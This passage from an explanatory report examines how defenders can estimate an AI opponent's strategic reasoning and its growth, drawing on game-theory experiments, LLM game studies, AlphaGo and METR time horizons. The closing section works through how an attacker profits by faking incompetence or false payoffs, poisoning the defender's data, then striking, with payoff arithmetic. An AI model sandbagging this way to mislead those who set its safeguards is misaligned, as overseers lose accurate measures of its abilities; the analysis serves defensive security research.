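Incentives matter as well. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, treat each further step of reasoning as something a player pays for in effort. If the *k*-th step costs *c*(*k*) and is worth *v*(*k*), the number of steps the player takes is

$$K = \min\{k : c(k) \le v(k) \ \text{and}\ c(k+1) > v(k+1)\}$$

Suppose the *k*-th step of reasoning requires *k*² units of effort and every step is worth 10 units. The player takes three steps, because the third requires 9 units and the fourth would require 16. If higher stakes make each step worth 30, the same player takes five. The number of steps the player works out, *K*, replaces capacity in the formula for the observed level, so a player facing a weak opponent may still use fewer steps than it has worked out.

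Alaoui and Penta tested the idea with a game in which two players each name a number from 11 to 20. Players receive as many tokens as the number they name, plus a bonus if it is exactly one below the other player's. A level-0 player names 20, a level-1 player 19, and so on. The experimenters grouped their subjects by degree programme or test score, told them which group their opponent came from, and varied the size of the bonus. Subjects played at deeper levels when the bonus was larger and when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated. The opponent's group mattered more when the incentive to think was weak. An estimate of an attacker's depth of reasoning from low-stakes play is therefore likely to be too low when the target is worth a lot to the attacker.

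#### Levels that do not travel

*On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) tested whether a player's level of reasoning in one game carries over to another, as a defender might hope. In the study, 116 students played ten games without feedback. In four "undercutting" games, a player usually wins by naming the number just below the opponent's. In the other six, each player tries to match a set multiple of the other's guess.

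| Games compared | How often a player showed the same level in both | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 58% | 26% |
| Two guessing games | 35% | 31% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27% | 29% |

Students' levels were fairly stable across the undercutting games but nearly random across the guessing games, and a student's level in one family did not help predict their level in the other. When one student reasoned more deeply than another in the undercutting games, their order was slightly more likely to reverse than to hold in the guessing games.

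Each student also played every game against the person in the room with the highest score on a set of quizzes, and against the one with the lowest. Students' levels were higher against the top scorer in the undercutting games, as the work of Agranov and colleagues would suggest, but did not change noticeably in the guessing games.

In this experiment, only 14% of choices exactly matched the number some level predicts, compared with 49% in an earlier experiment with the same kind of guessing game. Georganas and colleagues suspect that the difference came from the earlier experiment's longer instructions and its test of whether subjects could work out a best response. If so, an apparent limit on reasoning may only reflect a short explanation of the rules. They also warn that the usual method of fitting levels tends to classify random choices as level 1, because its curve for level 1 is flat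 enough to include numbers far from the predicted one.

### Language models that know whom they face

In their tests of language models, Zhang and Sarkar removed one of these confounds by telling the model how deeply its opponent reasoned. The correct depth is then one level more than the opponent's. They used four games that meet their condition, testing three up to level 10 and the fourth up to level 9.

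The *number game* resembles Alaoui and Penta's, with numbers from 50 to 70 and a bonus of 24 for naming exactly 2 less than the opponent. Level 0 names 70, level 1 names 68, and level 10 names 50. In the *auction*, two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids. Level 0 bids nothing, and each level bids one more than the last. In the *demand game*, two players claim parts of a prize of 20. Level 0 claims all of it, and most higher levels claim one less than the level below.

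In these three games, a model could work out the first step and then repeat the difference as many times as necessary. The fourth game prevents this shortcut. It is a *ring* of five players who earn bonuses when their numbers are in the right relation to their neighbours' numbers. The best responses run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12 and so on, so a model that keeps subtracting 3 goes wrong at the fourth step.

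The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model played at exactly the correct depth. The first figure is for trials that described the opponent's depth to the model, and the second is for trials that gave it only the opponent's past moves.

| Model | Number game | Auction | Demand game | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
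| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

With the description, Sonnet was exactly right in only 41 to 54% of trials, far behind the others, but it came within one level in 91 to 100%. Against opponents above level 3, it usually played one level short because the chain of best responses in its written reasoning had one step too few, though each response was correct. A tester who counted only exact hits would have called Sonnet a mediocre strategist, although it regularly reasoned eight or nine levels deep.

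Sonnet's errors began at the depth where the experimenters changed the wording. They described opponents up to level 3 in everyday language and deeper ones as numbered levels. Zhang and Sarkar note that their design cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth.

Students in the guessing games seldom got past level 3. All four models went far beyond level 3 when they knew who their opponents were. In the ring, they could not have done this by repeating a difference.

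### Good moves that look like mistakes

The scores varied much more when the models had to infer the opponent's depth, from about 90% in the number game to under 3% in the demand game. The low scores are partly due to the scoring rule, so they overstate how poorly the models read opponents.

The past moves came from opponents who chose noisily, following the quantal response formula. But the answer scored as correct was the best reply to the opponent's most likely move, as if the opponent never made mistakes. In the demand game, a level-1 opponent claims 19 only about 41% of the time under this formula, so the "correct" reply of 18 earns about 5.9 on average. A claim of 15 earns about 10.5, because it also wins against many of the opponent's smaller claims. In the auction, a level-5 opponent's most likely bid is 5. The "correct" reply of 6 earns about 3.0, while a bid of 7 earns about 3.9.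 When Zhang and Sarkar allowed an error of one level, the models' auction scores rose from 10–18% to 78–90%. At least some of the answers that were one level off may have been better moves than the ones scored as correct.

The most striking case is the number game at its greatest depth. In their written reasoning, the models identified the opponent almost exactly, as a player who would usually name 52, which made 50 the scored answer. But in 64 of 80 trials they named 70, the level-0 choice. Someone who saw only the moves would have concluded that the models do not think about their opponents at all.

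Here, too, the naive-looking move, naming 70, was the better one. The noisy opponent names 52 about 76% of the time, so naming 50 earns about 68.3 on average, while naming 70 earns 70 for certain. Against an opponent one level lower, undercutting is still better, since naming 52 earns about 72 on average, and there the models mostly did undercut. They switched to 70 exactly where undercutting stopped being worthwhile. This makes it hard to treat those 64 trials as failures of reasoning, though it doesn't prove that the models calculated the averages.

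The models' written reasoning helped the researchers here because it recorded a belief that their moves did not show. It is less dependable when the evidence is poor, because when past moves were noisier, the depth of the models' written reasoning no longer matched the depth of their actions. Written reasoning also may not describe the computation that produced the choice, and Zhang and Sarkar claim only to have measured whether the reasoning and the choice agree.

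Their records contain one more hint that the models have an ability they seldom use. In some trials, the model mentioned in its reasoning that the opponent might be thinking about the model's own choice. Sonnet did this in only 6% of the trials with past moves, but was correct in 40% of those, compared with 19% of the rest. All four models did better when they reasoned this way. This is only a correlation, because easier trials may have prompted the reasoning.

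### One model, many levels

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, estimated an average reasoning level for each of 22 models in 13 games, with 30 runs per game. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the results show how much a single model's level can vary between games. OpenAI's o1 scored 4.74 in one zero-sum game and 0.07 in a prisoner's dilemma-type game. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08 in the same zero-sum game and 4.23 in a game about cooperation. A defender who had measured R1 only in the zero-sum game would have concluded that it chooses nearly at random.

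Changing the prompt could have as large an effect as changing the game. When Jia and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step, its level rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in that zero-sum game and fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in one of the cooperation games.

Some of this variation probably has little to do with depth. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, betraying the other player scores higher whatever the other does, so a player at any level from 1 upwards betrays. A model that cooperates because it was trained to be cooperative would get a level near zero, however well it understood the game. In one of the coordination games, six models have exactly the same level, 4.225. That looks like the number the fitting method returns when a model makes the best choice every time. If so, it is the top of the scale, and the models could be capable of deeper reasoning than it can measure.

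According to Zhang and Sarkar, Kader and Lee found in 2024 that models trained to reason took about three steps of reasoning in a set of guessing games, where people take fewer than two. Georganas and colleagues used guessing games from the same original experiment and found that students' levels of reasoning hardly carried over from one game to the next. It is therefore risky to assume that the models take about three steps in general.

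The June 2026 study *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* covers one older model family, Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the two-thirds guessing game, larger models mostly guessed lower, which suggests deeper reasoning. The largest model was an exception, guessing 44.44 at every setting of sampling randomness. For a player who starts from 50, as the level-k model usually assumes, 44.44 is less than one full step of reasoning. But 44.44 is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so a player who starts from 100 reaches it in two steps. The guess alone does not show which of these happened.

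Another model in the family, with 3 billion parameters, guessed about 0.9, almost the equilibrium, but only when the researcher heavily compressed its parameters. With milder compression it guessed about 44.5, and the paper treats the low guess as an artefact. Estimating its level of reasoning from the low guess alone would have made a small model, damaged by compression, look like the deepest reasoner in the group.

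The paper's evidence that models reason at a steady level throughout a repeated game comes from the same model family. In a repeated game where players contribute to a shared pot, the 32-billion-parameter model almost never cut its contribution in the last round, even when the prompt made clear that the game was ending and the other players could no longer retaliate. According to the paper, more capable models in another benchmark do exploit the last round, so current systems may not show the same steadiness.

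### Games the models already know

Most of the errors so far make an opponent look weaker than it is, but well-known games can make it look stronger. Researchers have published work on the guessing game and similar games for decades, and language models have very probably trained on much of it. A model that recalls the published answer makes the same move as one that works it out.

Zhang and Sarkar describe two tests of this. Nie and colleagues (2026) replaced well-known games with randomly generated payoffs, and the models' performance fell sharply. Georgousis and colleagues (2026) changed the payoffs of familiar games so that the equilibrium moved, and the models kept playing the textbook strategy. A reasoning level fitted to the familiar version would have been too high for the altered one. To avoid this, Zhang and Sarkar changed the range and payoffs of their number game so that the published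 solution was no longer the best one.

Textbook play can also be too deep to beat ordinary players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* discusses a guessing-game study in which leading models guessed about 18, well below the 25 or so that would win against typical human players. The models may have remembered the theory or expected cleverer opponents, and their guesses fit either explanation.

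How much this kind of error matters to a defender depends on whether the attacker is familiar with the game. In a familiar game, an attacker that recalls the right move does as much damage as one that works it out, so the high estimate is correct for practical purposes. In an unfamiliar game, the defender will have prepared for a better attacker than the one it faces, which wastes protection but leaves nothing exposed.

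### A floor without a ceiling

A fitted level is most useful as a minimum. If a player repeatedly makes moves that only a level-9 player would make, and luck, memory and shortcuts cannot explain them, the player can reason at least that deeply in that game. The ring game comes close to meeting those conditions. A model choosing at random would pick the correct number in about 5% of trials, while three of the four models picked it in 71 to 87% of trials when they knew the opponent's level.

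A defender who wants to save on guards needs a maximum for the attacker's λ. For the vault plan fitted to λ = 1, that maximum is about 2.1. A long record of play at λ = 1 gives a precise estimate of how the attacker has been choosing, but it does not rule out that the same attacker would choose at λ = 3 if the vaults held more, if it respected the guard more, or if someone explained the game to it better.

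The experiments with people suggest a way to look for the opponent's maximum depth of reasoning. The defender can raise the stakes, match the opponent against a stronger player, make sure it understands the rules, and see whether its level rises. A rise shows that the earlier estimate was too low. If the level stays the same through all of these changes, a real limit becomes more likely, although a deliberately underperforming opponent would produce the same result.

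## How fast do learned opponents get stronger?

A defender who has found an opponent's real limit still needs to know how long that limit will last. The best-documented answers come from matches in which expert players judged a machine by its earlier games.

### AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five of their formal games of Go in London. Fan was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that runs to 9. DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, when it also announced a match in March against Lee Sedol, a 9-dan player with 18 international titles.

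Professionals who studied the October games found errors in the program's play, particularly in judging the board as a whole. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. When DeepMind announced the match, he said he had heard the program was getting stronger, but was confident of winning "at least this time". Hajin Lee, then secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances.

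AlphaGo had started by imitating about 30 million moves from strong players' online games, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes what DeepMind changed between the two matches. DeepMind made the neural networks larger and trained them for longer. It also changed the training data for the network that estimates who is winning. In the October version, that network had learned from games played by a simpler move-picking network alone. For the March version, it learned from games the whole program played against itself. DeepMind repeated this several times, so each round of stronger play supplied better examples for the next.

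AlphaGo won in March 2016 by 4–1, with Lee taking only the fourth game. Silver and colleagues later rated the October version at 3,144 and the March version at 3,739 on the Elo scale, where a lead of *D* points predicts an average score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

With *D* = 595 that comes to 0.97, so the March version should beat the October version in about 97 games out of 100. Ratings based on games between programs can exaggerate the difference a human opponent would notice. Accounts of the hardware AlphaGo used in March also conflict, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from training alone. Still, Lee may well have judged the October program correctly, but his evidence was five months old, and he expected some improvement but far too little.

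Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, made the same mistake with more recent evidence. After the first game of Lee's match, he wrote that AlphaGo could not beat him. A later version won 60 straight online games against professionals around New Year 2017 and beat Ke 3–0 that May. Its rating was 4,858, more than 1,100 points above the version Ke had watched 14 months earlier.

### Poker and Dota 2

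In April and May 2015, Claudico, a program by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against four professionals and lost 732,713 chips, or about 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands. Twenty months later, the researchers' new program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four professionals. Betting sites had made it a 4-to-1 underdog, but it won 1,766,250 chips, or about 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

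Two of the professionals, Dong Kim and Jason Les, played in both matches. Each had seen 20,000 hands of Claudico, a far longer record than Lee had of AlphaGo, but Libratus was a different program. The researchers had written new algorithms for it and used about 15 million processor-core hours, compared with two or three million for Claudico.

Libratus also improved during the match. The professionals met in the evenings to compare notes on its weaknesses. Overnight, the program computed better replies to the bet sizes the professionals had been using against it. It played the repaired strategy the next day, so some of what they had learned was already out of date.

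OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. In August 2018 it lost both its games against professionals at The International, the game's world championship. In April 2019, less than eight months later, it won 2–0 against OG, the team that had won that championship. Both events restricted the rules and the choice of characters. OG could watch recordings of the August games, but these were a poor guide to the strength of the April version. According to OpenAI, that version had received eight times as much training computation and won 99.9% of its games against the August one.

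People remember these matches partly because the machines improved so much. The matches therefore show that a sound judgement can become wrong within a few months, but not how often that happens. Computer Go programs improved much less in the years before AlphaGo. In 2012 one beat a 9-dan professional after starting with four extra stones on the board, and when AlphaGo appeared, other programs had still beaten players of that rank only with four or five. A professional who relied on the 2012 result would have been about right for three years. Recent play can also lead people to overestimate a program. OpenAI Five beat a team of commentators and former professionals less than three weeks before its losses at The International.

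### Rates for general AI systems

For general AI systems, the most widely used growth series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The calculation fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

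$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, and has nothing to do with how long the model itself works.

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and found a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. At the faster rate, horizons grow about sevenfold in a year and would slightly more than double in the five months between AlphaGo's two matches.

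People who study this growth professionally still underestimate it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looks back at a personal forecast, made on 14 January 2026, that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The estimate was very noisy, though, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the bottom of that range would mean almost no growth.

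The measurements are noisy because there are too few hard tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), responded with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

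#### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human testers were systematically fast or slow.

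A steady doubling time needn't mean steady progress, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Lengthening a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon also depends on which tasks are included. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies train for, so solving one or two more noticeably lengthens a model's horizon.

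The rate of improvement can also change. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a composite benchmark had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI assistance probably explained much of the acceleration, but it didn't have decisive evidence. A defender who extrapolates from the older rate would repeat Lee's mistake of allowing for too little growth.

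#### Paid work and research tasks

Scores have risen even faster on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A defender who had tested only one of those two would have greatly underestimated the best model available that same day.

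OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own research. For tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, the share that its agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Performance varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

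Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures like these refute the steep trends. Naam cites an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on METR's kind of tasks. That is 133 times the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the trends imply.

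Much of this disagreement depends on which success rate is used. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of OpenAI's two bands gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That implies a doubling time of about five months, which falls between METR's two estimates. The same curves put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, close to Naam's figure and hardly growing. These estimates are imprecise because there are only two points for each date and 80% lies outside both bands. Researchers may also have handed over different tasks as the agents improved. On this reading, OpenAI's agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks but very little better at reliably completing short ones.

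The first kind of progress helps an attacker who can fail repeatedly without consequences, but an attacker who gets a single attempt, and loses access if caught, needs the second. The same model could therefore be a much stronger opponent against one safeguard and only about as strong as before against another.

### Do general gains make a better opponent?

None of these measures involves an opponent, so they could in principle rise without any improvement in strategic competence. But the vault game suggests that some transfer is hard to avoid. An attacker that knows the guard's probabilities only has to compare 3(1 − *p*) with *p*. If it doesn't know them, it first has to watch the building, keep records and calculate frequencies. AI systems are improving quickly at long practical tasks like this, and getting better at this one would raise the attacker's measured λ even if the attacker became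 no better at guessing what a guard is thinking.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can devise new attacks on a simulated corporate network hardened against intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. The network is the institute's hardest test range, so Sol's score of zero is weak evidence of how close it was to succeeding. A defender who had set safeguards by that score would have had no intermediate result as a warning.

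There are fewer direct comparisons of model generations in games. Google DeepMind reported in February 2026 that its Gemini 3 models led the chess ratings on Game Arena, a site where language models play one another, and had improved significantly on the Gemini 2.5 generation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy et al., 2025) found that larger models did best at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, though smaller ones played adequately. Because it compares models by size, it offers only weak evidence of how much they improve from year to year. Nobody appears to have tracked λ, or the depth of a model's reasoning about others, over several generations with the game and instructions held fixed.

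#### Where gains have been uneven

Skills that require judgement have improved less evenly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*) and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

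The decline may not be real. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the earlier model's score was barely distinguishable from guessing. But the newer models did not show the large improvement here that they showed elsewhere.

Models have improved at another judgement task, designing new tests for AI systems, but are still weak at it. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but that its staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up.

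According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Of these weaknesses, this is the closest to strategic competence. The claim is a commentator's impression, based partly on other users' reactions. If it is right, a model can fall behind at reading other people's intentions while improving at nearly everything else. Such a model would be a poor negotiator but could still be excellent at attacking a guard whose schedule it can observe.

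A single growth rate for "ability" therefore doesn't convert into a growth rate for λ. The conversion matters a lot because the plan fitted to λ = 1 in the vault game stops being worthwhile after the attacker's λ doubles about once. For safeguards that an attacker can probe and calculate its way around, the faster rates seem more relevant. There is much less evidence for cases where success depends on persuading or anticipating a person.

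### Stronger with the same weights

An AI opponent can improve a great deal without any change to its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts in its neural network.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to the Go programs that beat Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, can choose a move in one pass through its network, or it can first use the network to search possible continuations. Silver and colleagues rated it at 3,055 Elo without search, slightly below the version that beat Fan, and at 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, far above the version that beat Lee. A tester who measured only the network without search would have underestimated the program by more than AlphaGo improved between October 2015 and May 2017.

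Language models gain from extra computation too, by writing out longer reasoning before they answer, or by making several attempts. METR gives figures that show what repeated attempts can add. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed third. Then its success rate with one attempt is

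$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 = 50\%$$

and with five independent attempts it is

$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac13\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2^5}\right) \approx 66\%$$

Further attempts add almost nothing, because the attacker still cannot do a third of the tasks. Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can recognise which one worked and the defender does not react to the failures.

Tools and instructions can help a model complete some of those unreachable tasks. METR runs each model with a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. The testers try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable scaffold, fix spurious failures, and later check whether the model had a large enough budget of text to work with. A published horizon therefore depends on the scaffold and the budget as well as the model. Someone with a better scaffold or a bigger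 budget may get more from the same model as soon as the day after METR publishes.

Rewording a model's input can be enough to make it a stronger opponent. Duffy and colleagues used data from Diplomacy games to repeatedly revise the text that describes the board, until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish full matches without extra training. Previously, researchers had needed either the largest models or special training. Such changes don't always help. Jia and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting made the same model reason more deeply in one game and less deeply in another.

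These gains are easy to miss because the model's name and version stay the same. Suppose a defender gives a model a written log of the guard's movements, asks it to choose a vault each night, and estimates its λ at 1. The estimate may be low only because the model is bad at counting entries in a long text. If its operator later lets it run a ten-line program that counts them, the same model could pick the less protected vault almost every time.

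## When does it pay an opponent to look weak?

An attacker that can already work out the guard's schedule may do better by playing as if it couldn't. But to pass as a bad player, it has to make some bad moves. Whether the deception is worth the losses depends mostly on how the defender acts on the false impression and how long the attacker has to keep it up.

### Faking what it wants

The easiest pretence is for the attacker to disguise what it wants without disguising its skill. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if the attacker gets into either target. The attacker gains 3 from getting into A, 1 from getting into B, and nothing if the target it attacks is guarded. The attacker's gains are the same as in the vault game, but here they differ from the defender's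 losses.

A defender who knows these values guards A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. Each target is then worth 0.75 to the attacker. By the usual convention, the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks A, so the defender loses 0.25 on average.

Now suppose the defender has to learn the values by trying different guard plans and watching which target the attacker picks. If the attacker acts as if A were worth only 1, the defender settles on guarding each target half the time. The attacker keeps attacking A and gains 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, twice what it gained by acting honestly, while the defender's loss doubles to 0.5. An attacker that really valued A at 1 could also attack A every night under this plan, so the defender can never detect the pretence from the attacks.

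Gan and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in security games generally. The attacker always has an optimal lie about its payoffs that leaves the defender playing its maximin strategy. If that strategy gives every target some protection but none of them full protection, every optimal lie has this effect, and one such lie is to pretend that the attacker's gains are exactly the defender's losses.

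The reason is fairly simple. Write $\bar u$ for the payoff that maximin guarantees. Whatever the defender has come to believe, it could always fall back on maximin, so it only adopts a plan that promises at least $\bar u$ at the target *t* it expects the attacker to hit:

$$u^d(c_t, t) \ge \bar u$$

Here $c_t$ is the probability of guarding target *t*. The condition sets a minimum for $c_t$, and the attacker gains less at *t* as $c_t$ rises, so no lie can get it more than it would gain with protection at the minimum. Posing as a pure enemy lowers protection to the minimum at every target at once, and the attacker then hits the target where it gains most.

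A defender can compute its maximin strategy without any data about the attacker, so it gained nothing by learning. But the theorem also shows that a defender fooled in this way ends up no worse off than one who was cautious from the start, provided the attacker keeps up the pretence. Gan and colleagues assume that it does, because a change in behaviour would alert the defender. They also leave out what each side wins and loses while the defender is still learning.

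### Faking incompetence

In the second kind of pretence, the defender knows the attacker's payoffs and estimates only its λ. In *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues let the attacker choose a value of λ and play as a genuine attacker with that λ would. Their example has one guard and two targets. The defender's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Guard's position | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
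|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Target 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

Target 1 is the better choice for the attacker even when it is guarded. A defender who knows the attacker is competent therefore always guards target 1 and gets 10, while the attacker gets 1. But a successful attack on target 2 would be a disaster for the defender, and an attacker choosing at random might well make one. If the attacker starts picking targets at random, the defender fits λ = 0 and moves the guard to target 2. The attacker's average payoff then rises to 4.5 and the defender's falls to −9.5. The attacker benefits from looking clumsy because the risk of a random attack on target 2 draws the guard away from target 1.

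Even so, −9.5 is better than the defender's maximin payoff of about −15.2. As long as the attacker keeps up its act, the defender cannot do worse than maximin, because it has the correct λ for the behaviour it will face and chooses its best plan against that behaviour. If the attacker dropped the act and hit target 1 every time, the defender would get −20.

In simulated games with randomly drawn payoffs, attackers that imitated the most profitable λ earned 61% more on average than honest ones. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues found that this λ was usually low, and that it rose as the two sides' interests became more directly opposed. Defenders rarely find all the evidence (rangers miss many of the snares in a large park), so an attacker cannot be sure what λ the defender will infer. Allowing for the worst case within a margin of error reduced the attacker's earnings by only about 4%.

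Nguyen, Vu and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, where the players' interests are completely opposed, an attacker that has to keep up its chosen λ can do no better than play perfectly, so it has no incentive to look weak. The defender can always choose the plan that leaves a perfect attacker with the least, and a clumsy attacker earns no more than a perfect one against that plan. In the vault game, permanent incompetence, real or faked, therefore only reduces what the attacker earns once the guard has adapted to it.

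### Dropping the act

An attacker that can vary its rationality over time does not face that restriction and can gain even in a zero-sum game. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021), in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, split the contest into two phases. In the first, the defender collects data and fits λ while the attacker plays deceptively. The defender then plans its defence, and the attacker plays perfectly in the second phase. They note that in a longer contest with many rounds of learning, the attacker could pretend in every round except the last.

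In their model, the deceiver hides in a crowd of honest but imperfect attackers, and the defender fits a single λ to everybody. A small share of false data can then do a lot. Suppose that the guard stands at the large vault every night and that the crowd has λ = 1, so 73% of its attacks go to the small vault. A deceiver now adds one attack for every four of the crowd's, always on the guarded vault. The share of attacks on the small vault falls to 58.5%, and the best-fitting λ becomes

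$$\ln\frac{0.585}{0.415} \approx 0.34$$

The deceiver has cut the estimate by two-thirds with a fifth of the data. In each false attack, it gave up the one unit it could have taken from the small vault.

The defender can work backwards from its estimate to the true values of λ that could have produced it. If it knows that at most one attack in five is false, an estimate of 0.34 is compatible with any true λ from 0 to 1. Butler and colleagues have the defender search for the range of possible values and plan for the worst case within it. In their experiments, this gave the defender significantly better results even when the range was wide.

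Butler and colleagues describe the contest in levels of reasoning, much like the level-*k* model. A level-1 defender believes the data, a level-2 attacker falsifies it, and a level-2 defender accounts for the possibility that it is false. A level-3 attacker would plan around that defense. Butler and colleagues stop there and don't prepare for a level-3 attacker because experiments show that most people reason at low levels, but a learned adversary may not share that limit.

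### What the pretence costs

The vault game gives a rough idea of when such a plan would benefit the opponent. The calculation is only an illustration, because the payoffs for real safeguards aren't known.

A perfect attacker whose strength is no secret earns 0.75 a night, and choosing at random costs it nothing while the guard still plays maximin. The costs begin once the defender has believed the pretence and moved the guard permanently to the large vault. From then on, a night of random play earns the attacker 0.50, which is 0.25 less than honesty would, and a night of striking at the small vault earns it 1, which is 0.25 more. Suppose that it fakes for *F* nights and strikes for *S* nights, with the contents of both vaults multiplied by $s_F$ on the first kind of night and $s_S$ on the second. Its total gain from concealment is

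$$0.25\,(S\,s_S - F\,s_F)$$

So concealment is worthwhile when the number of strike nights times their stakes exceeds the number of faking nights times theirs. With equal stakes, the attacker needs more strike nights than faking nights, and *S*, the number of strike nights, is limited by how long the defender takes to notice the change and move the guard back. The attacker would normally strike as soon as the guard moved. It has a reason to wait if the vaults will hold more later, or if the defender is about to do something hard to reverse, like dismissing the people who could staff a better defence. A hundred nights of faking cost the attacker 25 units. If it knows of one night when the vaults will hold 600 and 200, striking then would gain it twice that amount.

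Other pretences gain the attacker more relative to what it gives up. It can imitate λ = 1, which is close enough to competent play that the attacker gives up very little. If the defender treats past frequencies as fixed odds, the attacker can also fake a fixed habit of raiding the small vault.

| Pretence | Guard's response | Cost per faking night | Gain per strike night | Strike nights that repay 100 faking nights |
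|---|---|---|---|---|
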